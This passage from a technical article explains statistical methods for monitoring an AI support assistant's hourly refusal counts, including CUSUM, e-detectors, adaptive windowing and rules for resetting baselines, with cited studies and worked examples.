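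Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, show that part of this instability is unavoidable. Even a perfect, fixed 1% limit would produce about 10 exceedances in 1,000 hours, with a standard deviation of 3, by chance. A rule that must keep the total closer to 10 than that has to move the limit to compensate for chance variation. They prove that a guarantee involves no extra loss of accuracy, in terms of growth rates, if it tolerates deviations at least as large as chance produces, and that any tighter guarantee makes the limit less accurate from hour to hour. Several successors adapt faster after a shift, among them *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), which bounds the error over shorter periods, and *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025).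 Faster adaptation helps a forecaster but leaves a monitor less time to show that a shift happened.

### Leaving some hours undecided

When there is little data, a limit of 18 looks more precise than it is. *Online Adaptive Anomaly Thresholding with Confidence Sequences* (Sun, Sankararaman and Narayanaswamy, 2024) instead computes a range for the percentile. It uses a confidence sequence, which is a series of ranges, one for each moment, that with high probability all contain the true percentile. The method labels a value above the range an anomaly and a value below it normal, and it abstains when the value is inside the range. With 1,000 hours of refusal counts, an ordinary 95% confidence interval for the 99th percentile runs from about 17 to 19. A confidence sequence gives a wider range because it has to hold at every hour.

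If the data keep the same distribution, then with high probability the method makes no mistakes and abstains on a shrinking share of values. Sun and colleagues also prove that any method that never abstains keeps making mistakes as more data arrive. When the ranges computed from earlier and later data no longer overlap, their algorithm flags a change in the percentile and starts over, so it doesn't mix old and new data the way a rolling window does.

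However, "mistake" has a narrow meaning here. Sun and colleagues define an anomaly as any value above the true percentile, so 1% of normal hours are anomalies by definition, and a run without mistakes still flags them. The guarantee applies to the position of the limit and doesn't reduce how often an unchanged assistant exceeds it. It also assumes independent values without ties. Refusal counts have many ties, which the operator can break by adding a random fraction to each count. Abstentions are most useful in the first weeks, when the software can log a doubtful hour without alerting anyone.

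### Fixed and rolling baselines

These calculations don't determine whether the baseline should be fixed or moving. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) compares the two options in a simulation of five AI agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. The agents answered 50 questions. The correct answers to 40 of them never changed, while the other ten changed from time to time, as a weather report would. At each step, the agents questioned each other and stored what they learned. The researchers summarised the whole group's behaviour as one number per step and set limits around its mean, measured in standard deviations.

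Limits computed once, from steps 100 to 300, soon caused repeated false alarms because the number drifted below them. The drift was desirable, because agents that could not replace old answers with new ones fell to about 20% accuracy on the changing questions. The same series stayed mostly within limits computed from the most recent 200 steps. The comparison used one simulated system, and the researchers computed the number for each step using later steps, which a live monitor could not do. It still shows that a fixed reference can be useless for a system that is supposed to learn.

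Helm and colleagues also prove that, with a rolling window of w values, a permanent shift in the mean of the series can raise the alarm rate only during the first w steps. After that, every value in the window comes from the shifted series, and so does the new value. The shift has added the same amount to the new value and to the window's mean, so their difference and the standard deviation are the same as before the shift, and the alarm probability returns to its original level. During those w steps, the shift's apparent size shrinks steadily, with about three quarters of it left after a quarter of the window.

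The proof assumes that values are independent and that a shift leaves the shape of the distribution unchanged. Helm and colleagues acknowledge that their own simulated series doesn't meet the first condition. The second would exclude the assistant, whose refusal counts vary more at a 3% refusal rate than at 2%, but percentile limits don't need that condition. Once the values in the window and the next value all come from the post-shift distribution, the next value is equally likely to take any rank among them, whatever the distribution's shape. The exceedance rate therefore returns to its target, apart from the effect of ties.

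If the assistant's refusal share rises from 2% to 3% overnight, a 28-day window will contain a growing proportion of hours from after the change. The table gives the 99th percentile of this mixture of old and new hours.

| Days since the change | Upper limit | Chance that an hour exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 17.7% |
| 1 | 19 | 12.1% |
| 2 | 20 | 8.0% |
| 4 | 21 | 5.0% |
| 7 | 22 | 3.1% |
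| 14 | 23 | 1.8% |
| 28 | 25 | 0.5% |

Within a week the upper limit climbs from 18 to 22. About 12 values exceed the limit that week, compared with 30 under a fixed reference and one in a normal week. Most of the exceedances that the change causes under the rolling envelope therefore occur in the first few days, long before the 28 days are over. A seven-day window would adjust to the change four times as fast. A user who wants to shift the baseline on purpose can do it slowly enough to avoid even these early exceedances.

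The lower limit also rises, from 4 to 7. If the operator repairs the fault after a month, the assistant returns to 10 refusals an hour, and 13% of hours now fall below the envelope, so the repair looks like an anomaly. For an important series, it is safer to compute both a rolling envelope to detect sudden bursts and a fixed one, reviewed every few months, to detect lasting changes. The fixed envelope requires storing two numbers per series.

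## Detecting a lasting change

A fixed envelope keeps the old baseline, but it still tests each hour separately. After the assistant's refusal share rises from 2% to 3%, it takes about six hours for an hourly count to exceed the envelope, and that first exceedance looks just like the false ones that occur about once a week. Hours with 13, 15 or 17 refusals stay within the envelope because each count is ordinary on its own, but a changepoint test adds up their small deviations from the baseline.

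### The cumulative sum

Page's cumulative-sum test, usually called CUSUM, keeps a running total S and updates it every hour:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k), where zₜ = (xₜ − μ)/σ.

Here x is the hour's refusal count, μ and σ are the baseline mean and standard deviation (10 and 3.1), and k is an *allowance* subtracted every hour. The test raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold h. The allowance keeps bringing S back to zero while nothing is wrong; chance deviations would otherwise eventually carry it past any threshold. μ and σ should come from a fixed reference, not a rolling window.

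The usual allowance is half the shift that the operator wants to detect quickly, according to *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, part of an online textbook on quality control. The move from 10 refusals to 15 is 1.6 standard deviations, so the allowance, k, is 0.8. A common threshold is 5 standard deviations. The operator therefore subtracts 12.5 refusals from each count and raises an alarm when the total exceeds 15.7. The counts below are from the lasting change described at the start, which began at 15:00.

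| Hour starting | Refusals | Refusals minus 12.5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15:00 | 16 | +3.5 | 3.5 |
| 16:00 | 13 | +0.5 | 4.0 |
| 17:00 | 17 | +4.5 | 8.5 |
| 18:00 | 12 | −0.5 | 8.0 |
| 19:00 | 15 | +2.5 | 10.5 |
| 20:00 | 19 | +6.5 | 17.0 |

The alarm comes at 21:00, after six hours. The total was last at zero just before 15:00, which is the test's estimate of when the change began. Refusals have averaged 15.3 an hour since then, an estimated share of 3.1%. By contrast, the single odd hour with 22 refusals raises the total to 9.5, and the next two hours, with 11 and 9, bring it down to 4.5.

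If the counts followed a normal distribution, the average detection delay for a rise to 3% would be about 7 hours and the average run length about 14,600 hours, or 20 months. Refusal counts actually follow a binomial distribution with a longer upper tail, which reduces the run length to about 5,600 hours, or nearly eight months, but leaves the delay at about 7 hours. Raising the threshold to 18 refusals brings the run length back to roughly 14,600 hours and adds about an hour to the delay.

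Even without that correction, the test is much better than a limit on single hours. The envelope with its upper limit widened to 22 takes 33 hours to detect the same rise and still raises more false alarms.

A second total, with the signs reversed, detects a fall in refusals. Values in the long tail now lower the total, so this test's run length is roughly 75,000 hours. Skewed data can therefore lengthen or shorten the run length. *Distribution-free cumulative sum control charts using bootstrap-based control limits* (2009) also found in simulations that skewed data moved the conventional chart's run length far from its intended value.

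Single-hour limits remain useful for large shifts. The textbook compares three-sigma limits on normal data with a two-sided CUSUM that has an allowance of 0.5 and a threshold of 5. For a shift of half a standard deviation, the average delay is 155 observations with the limits and 38 with the CUSUM. For a shift of three standard deviations, the average delay is 2.0 observations with the limits and 2.6 with the CUSUM. Engineers therefore often run both, according to the textbook.

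A CUSUM detects small changes sooner when the measurement interval is longer. If the refusal share rises only to 2.2%, the average hourly count stays below 12.5, and the hourly CUSUM takes about 17 days to raise an alarm. In daily totals, the same rise is again 1.6 standard deviations, and a CUSUM with the same settings detects it in about a week.

### Outliers, short baselines and correlated hours

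One extreme hour can set off the CUSUM by itself, and for the assistant, 29 refusals are enough. *Real Time Anomaly Detection And Categorisation* (2020) notes that CUSUM is not designed for data with isolated outliers and proposes a method that handles them separately from runs of unusual values. Capping each hour's count at 22 is simpler. No hour can then add more than 9.5 to the total, so an alarm requires at least two unusual hours, and the envelope still flags an extreme hour.

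An error in the baseline mean is harder to notice because it enters the total every hour. With one week of data, the mean has a standard error of 0.24 refusals. An estimate that is too low by that amount halves the run length. Six weeks of data reduce the standard error to 0.1.

The most important assumption is that hours are independent. If one customer's problem lasts all afternoon, high counts follow one another even though the assistant hasn't changed, and the CUSUM adds them up as if each were independent evidence. Suppose neighbouring hours have a correlation of φ = 0.3, and the correlation decays geometrically as hours get further apart. The variance of a long sum is then (1 + φ)/(1 − φ) ≈ 1.86 times what it would be if hours were independent. A rough calculation on normal data shows the run length falling from 14,600 hours to around 1,000.

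*Real Time Anomaly Detection And Categorisation* shows this effect in simulations, where correlated data caused false detections more often than independent data. Multiplying the method's penalty for each anomaly by the factor above restored the run length almost exactly, but the delay then depended on the correlation. For the assistant, the matching correction raises the threshold from 5 to 9.3 standard deviations and the average delay from 7 hours to about 12.

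Another option is to predict each hour's count from the preceding ones and monitor the prediction errors. *Distribution-free cumulative sum control charts using bootstrap-based control limits* does this with data from aluminium smelting and calls it pre-whitening. A lasting change shows up less in the errors than in the counts, because the prediction rises once the higher counts have begun. With φ = 0.3, only 70% of the shift is left in the errors after the first hour.

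The operator can also set the threshold directly from past data. *Nonparametric monitoring of sunspot number observations* (2021) uses a block bootstrap because no model was available for the distribution or correlation of the data. For the assistant, the operator would cut the baseline into blocks of, say, one day and draw blocks at random to build long artificial histories. The operator then runs the CUSUM on these histories and adjusts the threshold until the average run length is right. The blocks preserve the skew and the correlation within a day. However, the bootstrap can't produce a kind of bad afternoon that never occurred in the baseline.

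### Other families of tests

CUSUM suits a live count or share when the operator can name the size of change that matters. Other tests answer different questions.

*Segmentation* looks for changes in a complete stretch of past data. PELT, short for Pruned Exact Linear Time, chooses the division into segments with the lowest total cost. The cost is the sum of how badly each segment fits a constant distribution, plus a fixed penalty for every changepoint. Suppose a week of hourly counts averages 10 and the next seven hours average 15.1. Splitting the data there reduces the squared error, in units of the variance, by about 18. A common penalty, twice the natural logarithm of the number of hours, is 10.3, so the split lowers the total cost. PELT is fast because it discards candidate changepoints that can no longer be part of the best solution.

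E-divisive, another segmentation method, makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. It finds the split that makes the two sides most different, measured by the distances between pairs of values, and shuffles the data to test whether chance could explain the difference. It then repeats the search within each part. An operator can use segmentation to check that the baseline contains no change or, after an alarm, to find when the change happened.

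The number of changes that changepoint detection finds depends heavily on its settings. *In Datacenter Performance, The Only Constant Is Change* (Duplyakin, Uta and colleagues, 2020) applied an outlier-resistant segmentation method to nearly 6.9 million benchmark results, collected from more than 1,600 machines over two years and nine months. It found between 583 and 2,439 changepoints, depending on the sensitivity setting.

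*Bayesian online detection* assigns a probability to each possible number of hours since the last change. Every hour, each of these numbers either grows by one or, with a small prior probability, resets to zero. The method then reweights the possibilities by how well each one predicted the new count. This gives results such as a 70% probability of a change in the last ten hours. The method suits an operator who has a reasonable idea of how often changes occur and what distribution the data follow.

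*Kernel two-sample tests* compare two sets of complex items, such as text embeddings, by scoring the similarity of each pair. If items are more similar within each set than across the sets, the sets probably come from different distributions. These tests can detect changes that no single count would show, but their power depends on which similarity score is used.

### The comparison at Mozilla

*Exploring Statistical Change Point Detection Techniques for Performance Anomaly Detection at Mozilla* (Besbes, Mierzwinski and colleagues, 2026) compared these families on real data from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Mozilla repeatedly measures the speed of its software to find code changes that slow it down. Its current detector compares the 12 to 24 measurements before a code revision with the 12 from that revision onwards. It raises an alert if a t-statistic, the difference in means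 relative to the noise, exceeds 7 and the change is larger than 2%. Of 3,912 groups of alerts recorded over a year, engineers had marked 12.5% as false, and 31.2% were still unresolved.

Those records couldn't reveal most of the missed changes, so the researchers asked eleven Mozilla engineers to mark changes by hand in 174 series, with about five engineers per series. The researchers then tested 25 methods and 15 voting schemes, counting a detection as correct if it lay within five measurements of a change an engineer had marked. Precision is the share of detections that were correct, recall is the share of marked changes that a method found, and F1 combines the two. The table gives each method's scores at its best single setting, except for Mozilla's detector, which the researchers did not tune.

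| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mozilla's current detector | 99% | 58% | 0.71 |
| E-divisive | 76% | 76% | 0.74 |
| Kernel changepoint analysis | 70% | 83% | 0.73 |
| Bayesian online detection | 73% | 68% | 0.67 |
| PELT | 70% | 69% | 0.66 |
| CUSUM | 37% | 33% | 0.31 |
| Agreement of three out of four offline methods | 86% | 75% | 0.78 |
| Never reporting a change | 100% | 27% | 0.41 |

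The last row scores above zero because some annotators saw no change in a series, and because the scoring counts the start of every series as a change that all methods find.

CUSUM did worse than never reporting a change, even at the best of 750 settings. The scoring may be part of the reason, because a CUSUM alarm that arrives seven measurements after a change falls outside the margin of five even though the test has worked as designed. It can't be the whole reason, since some online methods that can place a change earlier in their window also scored poorly. The offline methods had an advantage because they used data from after each change as well as before it. A live monitor would have to wait for those data, and that wait is part of its detection delay.

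Voting worked because the methods made different mistakes. The best scheme combined E-divisive, the kernel method, binary segmentation and a nonparametric segmentation method, and required three of the four to agree. The researchers chose the settings on the same 174 series that they used for scoring, so results on new data could be worse. Disagreement among annotators also limits what can be concluded from the scores. Of the changes, 22% were marked by only one annotator and 24% by all annotators of the series.

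Of the twelve Mozilla practitioners who answered a follow-up survey, eleven wanted to prioritize reducing missed changes, and none chose a single statistical method for deployment. When the team began installing a voting scheme, it reduced the margin from five measurements to one, because five covered a full day and could merge two separate regressions. Several tests also returned p-values so small that the computer stored them as zero. Adjacent revisions then tied for the strongest evidence, and the system raised an alert for each one until the team changed the rule.

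### An alarm as a winning bet

The run lengths calculated for CUSUM depend on the distribution of the data. In *E-detectors*, Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) developed tests with a guaranteed minimum run length for much broader classes of data. An e-detector can be thought of as a betting game in which the bettor can expect to make money only if the data depart from the baseline.

Suppose someone bets one dollar each hour that the assistant's refusal share has risen to 3%. The payout for each dollar is the probability of the hour's count at a 3% share divided by its probability at 2%. An hour with 10 refusals turns a dollar into 38 cents, and an hour with 15 turns it into about three dollars. If the true share is 2%, the average payout is exactly one dollar, so no strategy makes money on average. Every bet stays in the game, and the bettor adds a new dollar at the start of each hour because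 the change could begin at any time. With M for the total wealth and L for the payout per dollar,

Mₜ = (Mₜ₋₁ + 1) × Lₜ.

The total starts at zero at 15:00, and hourly counts of 16, 13, 17, 12, 15, 19 and 14 bring it to about 4.6, 7.4, 58, 51, 159, 2,550 and 5,096 dollars in turn. The last total passes the alarm level of 5,000 dollars, so the test detects the change after seven hours.

One dollar is put in each hour. While nothing has changed, the expected wealth at any stopping time is at most the expected number of dollars put in, which equals the expected number of hours. An alarm requires wealth of at least 1/α, here 5,000 dollars, so the average wait for a false alarm is at least 5,000 hours. This guarantee requires neither a normal distribution nor a simulation.

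CUSUM is closely related, but it uses only the most successful bet instead of adding up all the bets. The logarithm of that bet's wealth rises and falls like the total S. The average of several e-detectors is also an e-detector, so an operator who doesn't know the size of the change can split the stake between bets on 2.5%, 3% and 4%.

Shin and colleagues also construct bets that don't need a complete model of the data. Their example uses the winning and losing margins of the Cleveland Cavaliers, an American basketball team. They defined poor performance as an average margin of −1 or lower and assumed only that no margin exceeds 80 points. They set the minimum run length at 1,000 games, more than ten regular seasons. The test detected the team's improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned.

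The framework doesn't require independent observations, but each bet must be unprofitable on average given everything that has happened before it. If an hour with many refusals makes another more likely, the expected refusal share after that hour is above 2%, and the bet becomes profitable without any change in the assistant. The operator then has to widen the definition of normal, for example to any share up to 2.4%, or account for the correlation in the bet.

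### Learning what to bet on

A monitor that bets only on the share of refusals can't detect an update that changes the assistant's tone but not its refusals. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that learns what to measure as texts or images arrive. Changing the measure after looking at the data would void a conventional test's false-alarm guarantee, but a betting monitor keeps its guarantee if it fixes each bet before the next item arrives.

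The monitor repeats four steps:

1. Estimate from past items when a change might have occurred, and train a classifier to tell the items before that point from those after it.
2. Apply the classifier to the next item. A high score means that the item looks like those after the suspected change.
3. Subtract the average score of a *calibration set*, a collection of items known to come from normal operation.
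4. Add one dollar to the wealth and multiply the sum by 1 plus half of this difference.

The calibration set is necessary because the exact average score of normal texts is unknown. The classifier must not train on that set, or the comparison would be biased. The run-length guarantee becomes exact only as the calibration set grows, so the researchers simulated sets of 10, 30, 100 and 1,000 items to find out how large it has to be. The average run length fell short of its target only with 10 items and the longest target, 10,000 observations. They used 30 items in all further experiments.

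Zhou and colleagues compared four adaptive monitors. The first used embeddings directly. The second used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks an embedding into a small number of features. The third, the concept monitor, used the language model GPT-4.1 mini to propose and answer yes-or-no questions about the items. The fourth averaged the wealth of the embedding and concept monitors. The fixed monitors used for comparison measured either the distance from typical calibration items or the similarity to a direction defined in advance by a text description.

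The first test used restaurant reviews, in which the share that mentioned ambiance rose from 52% to 88%. The second used photographs of seabirds, in which either yellow bills or white crowns became more common. The third used clinical notes from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), where AI software drafts notes for doctors to edit.

| Test | Change | Fastest monitor | Next |
|---|---|---|---|
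| Restaurant reviews | Ambiance mentioned in 52%, then 88% | Concept | Average of two |
| Bird images, yellow bills | 17%, then 64% | Average of two | Concept |
| Bird images, white crowns | 30%, then 95% | Average of two | Concept |
| UCSF clinical notes | Update to the drafting model | Average of two, and embedding | Autoencoder, and concept |

In the review test, the concept monitor arrived at questions such as whether the review mentions the restaurant's atmosphere. It was only slightly slower to detect the change than an artificial monitor that used the true difference between the two sets of reviews. A fixed monitor given a written description of the correct change was surprisingly slow. The researchers concluded that even someone who knows what will change will find it hard to write a text whose embedding points in the right direction.

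The UCSF test most resembles the support assistant's situation. The vendor updated the rheumatology department's model on 25 February 2026 and disclosed the date but no details. Zhou and colleagues collected 300 notes from the 60 days before the update and 190 from the 60 days after it. Each observation was the doctor's edits to the draft, with a few words of context. All four adaptive monitors detected the update much faster than the fixed ones.

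The concept monitor was slower here because the update changed the whole structure of the drafts, which embeddings capture well. But its questions made clear what had changed. For questions about unneeded content, such as whether the doctor removed redundant sections, the answer was yes for an average of 79% of notes before the update and 60% after it. Many rheumatologists also reported that the drafts had become better structured and less cluttered. The UCSF team that runs the software found the concept monitor more useful for deciding what to do next. It was also expensive, at a median of $13.59 for a sequence of 250 notes. At that rate, monitoring all 12,000 of the assistant's daily conversations would cost about $650 a day, so the operator would have to sample them.

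The theory behind these monitors assumes that successive items are independent, and the experiments largely ensured that they were. The researchers built each test sequence by drawing notes from the "before" and "after" collections, not by following the order in which the doctors wrote them. In live use, one doctor may edit ten notes in a row, or a clinic may see similar patients on the same day. An adaptive monitor could learn such a temporary cluster and bet that it will continue. The researchers checked for false alarms on unchanged sequences of reviews and bird images, but not of clinical notes.

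A calibration set of 30 is riskier than the average run length suggests. Suppose normal conversations have an average score of 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.22, as in one of the simulations, and the classifier stays the same. In about one case in six, the average of 30 calibration conversations is 0.46 or lower. Each bet then gains about 2% on average although nothing has changed, which outweighs the loss of about 0.6% that ordinary variation causes. Wealth reaches 10,000 dollars within a few hundred conversations, or about an hour of the assistant's traffic. The average run length doesn't reflect this risk because it also includes calibration sets that err in the other direction, which almost never cause a false alarm. With 1,000 calibration conversations, the average gain from an equally unlucky set is less than 0.4% per bet, too little to make up for the loss. The assistant handles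 that many conversations in two hours, but the operator should draw them from several weeks so that they include nights, weekends and different customers.

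## Deciding when to reset the baseline

After the CUSUM alarm at 21:00, the operator of the support assistant knows that the refusal rate has probably risen from 2% to about 3% since 15:00. Resetting the baseline is justified only if the change is real, someone knows its cause and the new rate is acceptable.

If the extra refusals come from a phone launch, as in the earlier example of customers who want second-hand phones unlocked, staff can find the cause in the topic shares and read a sample of the refusals. Once they confirm that the refusals are correct, 3% becomes the new baseline. But if somebody deleted the refund page from the document collection, the assistant may turn away customers it used to help. The cause is clear, but the new state is unacceptable, so the operator restores the page and keeps the old baseline to check whether the repair worked. The operator also keeps the old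 baseline while the cause is still unknown.

An automatic reset treats all three cases alike. After the loss of the refund page, it would produce limits of about 7 and 25, and the faulty assistant would look normal for as long as the fault lasted.

But an outdated baseline also trains staff to ignore alerts and makes new faults harder to detect. If the operator doesn't reset after the phone launch, about four hours a day exceed the old upper limit, and staff learn to ignore them. Suppose the assistant later starts answering half of the requests it should refuse, so refusals fall from 15 an hour to 7.5. With the old baseline, the CUSUM for falls adds up only shortfalls below 7.5 and takes about two days to raise an alarm, compared with about five hours with a baseline of 15.

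### Written rules from factories and hospitals

Users of control charts have argued for decades about when to recalculate their limits. Wheeler's *When Do I Recalculate My Limits?* (1996) gives four questions from Perry Regier of Dow Chemical. Do the data behave distinctly differently than before? Does anyone know why? Is the new behaviour desirable? Does the organisation intend and expect it to continue? New limits are justified if all four answers are yes. If the data don't behave differently, new limits aren't needed. If the answer to any other question is no, engineers should look for the cause or remove it "instead of tinkering with the limits".

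Health services use the same charts for waiting times, complaints and treatment results. NHS England and NHS Improvement's *Making data count* (2019) has a flow chart with three questions: whether the data show a significant improvement or deterioration, whether staff can identify a real change in the process that caused it, and whether it has lasted for enough data points. Unlike Regier's list, the flow chart doesn't include whether the new state is desirable, so a lasting deterioration with a known cause would meet all three conditions. The guide partly makes up for this by telling analysts to talk to the team that runs the process before they recalculate. The Clinical Excellence Commission's *Statistical process control chart*, from New South Wales, says more explicitly that staff should investigate a worrying change and act to prevent another.

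The trade site iSixSigma permits new limits when nobody can remove the cause of a change, even though the process has become worse. The assistant's operator could face this choice if a supplier's model refuses too much and no available setting corrects it. Resetting the baseline then means accepting a known defect, and the record should name the person who accepted it.

The NHS guide uses dice to show what happens when analysts reset too early. Its example data come from 15 throws of an ordinary die, then 12 more with 20 added to each result, as if a new treatment had increased the number of successful outcomes. An analyst nicknamed Shifty recalculates the limits after only four of the higher values. Four values are too few to reflect the true variation, so three later throws look like signals even though the die is the same. A second analyst, Reluctant, never recalculates, so further changes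 are likely to stay hidden. The guide recommends the approach of a third, Measured, who waits for 15 weeks of unusual values, consults the team and then recalculates. The new limits reveal a decline that the guide had added at the end of the data.

Advice on how long to wait varies. NHS Education for Scotland's *SPC charts* requires at least 20 values for the most common type of chart. Bahuleyan (2025), in *Application of Statistical Process Control Charts Rules, An Art or Science?*, reports that NHS England's chart specialists say there is no formula, but that eight or more values are a good rule of thumb and 15 to 20 are ideal. Wheeler calls limits temporary if they are based on fewer than 15 to 20 values, and sees little point in revising limits based on more than 50.

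These numbers don't transfer directly to the assistant. The health-service charts often have one value a month, so 20 values cover almost two years. The assistant produces 20 hourly values in less than a day, which is too short a period to include a full weekend. The charts also base their limits on an average and a typical variation, which take much less data to estimate than a 99th percentile. For the assistant, the waiting time should be at least a full week, regardless of the number of values.

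### The case for automatic resets

An operator with thousands of series can't have staff discuss every alarm. Ma, Zhang and colleagues, in *Robust and Rapid Adaption for Concept Drift in Software System Anomaly Detection* (2018), counted more than 3,000 lasting shifts a day in the measurements of Sogou, a large Chinese search engine. Staff expected over 80% of them, for instance because they had moved traffic from one data centre to another. At one minute per shift, reviewing them all would take 50 hours of work a day. Even a smaller system that tracks ten measures in each of 20 slices of the assistant's traffic has 200 series. If each has an average run length of 5,600 hours, there will be a false alarm every 28 hours on average.

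ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, removes people from the decision entirely. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, designed it so that users don't have to guess how quickly their data will change. For refusals, each conversation counts as 1 or 0, and the procedure runs as follows:

1. Add the newest conversation to the window.
2. Split the window into an older part with n₀ conversations and a newer part with n₁, at every possible point, and compare the refusal shares of the two parts.
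3. If the shares differ by more than a threshold ε at any split, drop the oldest conversations.
4. Continue until no split gives a difference larger than ε.

A faster version stores summaries of blocks of data and tests only the splits between blocks. One form of the threshold is

ε = √((2/m) · σ² · ln(2/δ′)) + (2/(3m)) · ln(2/δ′), where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁.

Here σ² is the variance of the values in the window, and δ′ is the permitted probability of a false cut, δ, divided by the number of conversations in the window. The division accounts for the many splits the procedure tests. The threshold falls as both parts grow, so detecting a small difference requires more data than detecting a large one.

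With six weeks of past conversations and δ = 0.2%, a rise in the refusal share from 2% to 3% exceeds ADWIN's threshold after about 10,600 new conversations, or 21 hours. CUSUM needs only about seven hours, but the operator has to supply the baseline mean and the size of the shift. ADWIN also drops no more old data than necessary. By a rough calculation, conversations from before the change could still make up nearly half of the window two days later, so the window would then be a poor source for new percentile limits. ADWIN tests only whether the refusal share has changed, so the new phone and the missing refund page would lead to the same cut.

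### StepWise: asking a person one question

StepWise, the system that Ma and colleagues built at Sogou, automates everything except the judgement about whether a shift was expected. It works in three stages:

1. Every minute, the software scores how much the most recent values differ from those before them, using a window of six minutes. A score that is extreme compared with the series' own past scores marks a lasting shift, so nobody has to set a threshold for each series.
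2. The software checks the log of code updates, configuration changes and traffic moves, and tests statistically whether one of them caused the shift. An operator then confirms whether staff expected it. If they didn't, they roll the change back.
3. After an expected shift, the software pairs each new value with the old median for the same time of day and fits a straight line through the pairs. It uses this line to convert new values to the old scale before passing them to the existing detectors. It refits the line for one day as more values arrive.

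StepWise therefore changes the detector's input and keeps its limits unchanged. The old baseline remains useful, and the detector doesn't need weeks of new data.

Ma and colleagues tested this on 288 series from six months, with seven common detectors and 282 expected shifts. Adaptation raised the detectors' F1 score by 206% on average. One very poor detector, a fixed threshold, raises that average a lot because its F1 score went from 5% to 48% after upward shifts. The median gain across the reported results is 135%. For an exponentially weighted moving average, which gives recent values more weight, false alarms after upward shifts fell from 4,805 to 233, while missed anomalous points rose from 0 to 104. The study did not test the simplest alternative, recomputing the limits from the new data. The reported delay of about six minutes excludes the time an operator takes to confirm the shift.

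The method depends on a strong daily pattern and a linear relation between old and new values. With 500 conversations every hour and a 2% refusal rate, the old medians are all close to 10, too close together to fit a line. With 900 conversations an hour by day and 100 at night, a rise in the refusal rate from 2% to 3% increases hourly refusals from 18 to 27 by day and from 2 to 3 at night, so the line has a slope of 1.5. Dividing new counts by 1.5 restores the old averages but shrinks the variation too much. The standard deviation of a daytime count was 4.2 before the change but is 3.4 after conversion, so the old envelope is now nearly a quarter too wide.

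### Separate limits for every regime

Li and Gautam (2025), in *Segmented Confidence Sequences and Multi-Scale Adaptive Confidence Segments for Anomaly Detection*, give each regime its own limits. A regime is a stretch of data with roughly constant level and spread. In the main version of Segmented Confidence Sequences, the software does the following:

1. It finds the split that most reduces the squared distances of the values from the mean of their part. It accepts the split if the total falls below 70% of its previous value, or below 50% for moderately variable series, and then searches within each part.
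2. It computes the mean and standard deviation of each segment and sets limits 1.5 standard deviations on either side of the mean, or 1.8 if the user wants more than 95% confidence.
3. It assigns each new value to a segment and flags values outside that segment's limits. An optional filter removes flags for values that aren't extreme in the series as a whole.

Li and Gautam, who work at NVIDIA, compared this with a fixed 99th percentile on six datasets. On sensor data from silicon wafer production, detections rose from 6 to 30 of 143 defects, but false alarms rose from 12 to 104. The F1 score almost tripled, from 0.07 to 0.22, although the share of alarms that were correct fell from 33% to 22%. Some of the gain may come from raising more alarms, since the comparison doesn't include a fixed threshold low enough to flag as many values. On processor-use data at the stricter setting, a variant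 that finds regimes by clustering had a lower F1 score than the fixed percentile. Li and Gautam acknowledge that segmentation may fail on very stable or noisy series.

For the assistant's refusals, limits at 1.8 standard deviations would flag about 7.5% of normal hours, or nearly two a day. The paper claims guaranteed false-alarm rates, but a fixed multiple of the standard deviation cannot guarantee a rate for data of every shape. Segmentation would also be slow. If the refusal rate rose from 2% to 3% after six weeks, splitting the data at the rise would reduce the squared distances enough to pass the 70% rule only once the new rate had lasted about two weeks. A fault that passed the rule would then get its own limits, just as a harmless change would.

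### Dividing the work

A sensible compromise is to let software reset the baselines for low-stakes series and require human approval for the rest. For the assistant, the automatic group could include requests per hour, active accounts and tokens per request. Resets for refusals, classifier flags and the share of customers who ask for a human should require approval, because a lasting change in any of them may mean that the assistant is failing people. If nobody responds to a request for approval, the old baseline stays.

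Staff can save time by approving each cause once instead of approving every shifted series separately. At Sogou, software changes accounted for 95% of the lasting shifts, and traffic moves alone accounted for 62%. One traffic move can shift the series of many servers, so a single decision can cover all of them. Similarly, the assistant's operator could approve the phone launch once for refusals, topic shares and conversation length, after checking that the launch explains each shift.

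If every alarm automatically triggers a reset, false alarms will also erase valid baselines. A series that never changes will lose its baseline about once every 5,600 hours. Rebuilding it takes four weeks, so the series will spend about 12% of its time on an incomplete baseline.

### The weeks after a reset

A new baseline for the assistant starts with almost no data and needs at least 12 days of counts, preferably four weeks. If the operator used the lowest and highest hourly counts from the first 24 hours as limits, each later hour would have about a 4% chance of falling below the lower limit and the same chance of exceeding the upper one, causing nearly two false alarms a day.

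For a refusal count, the operator can compute wider provisional limits from a formula. One day at the new level contains 12,000 conversations, enough to estimate a 3% share to within about 0.3 percentage points. The upper limit is then the 99th percentile for a share of 3.3%, and the lower limit is the 1st percentile for 2.7%. The resulting envelope runs from 6 to 26, slightly wider than the true envelope of 7 to 25. The calculation assumes that conversations are independent, so real traffic may need somewhat wider limits. It also doesn't work for token use or embedding distances, because they follow no such simple formula.

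For these cases, Wheeler describes a shortcut that combines the new average with the old measure of spread if only the level has moved. For refusals, this would shift the envelope from 4–18 to 9–23. But refusal counts vary more at a higher level, so about 5% of normal hours would fall outside the new envelope. The shortcut is better suited to a measure such as answer length, provided its spread has stayed the same.

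The old baseline should keep running in the background. If refusals return to 10 an hour, the operator can see at once that this rate fits the old baseline and restore it instead of building a third.

Before a planned change, such as new instructions for the assistant, the operator can collect data through a trial release. If a randomly chosen 10% of conversations use the new instructions for two weeks, the operator gets 16,800 conversations, enough to estimate the refusal share to within about 0.26 percentage points. But the trial has only 50 conversations an hour, so its hourly counts can't be used directly as a baseline for hours with 500. The operator can combine trial hours in groups of ten or use the formula above. A new model version requires additional checks.

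### Misplaced, temporary and repeated changes

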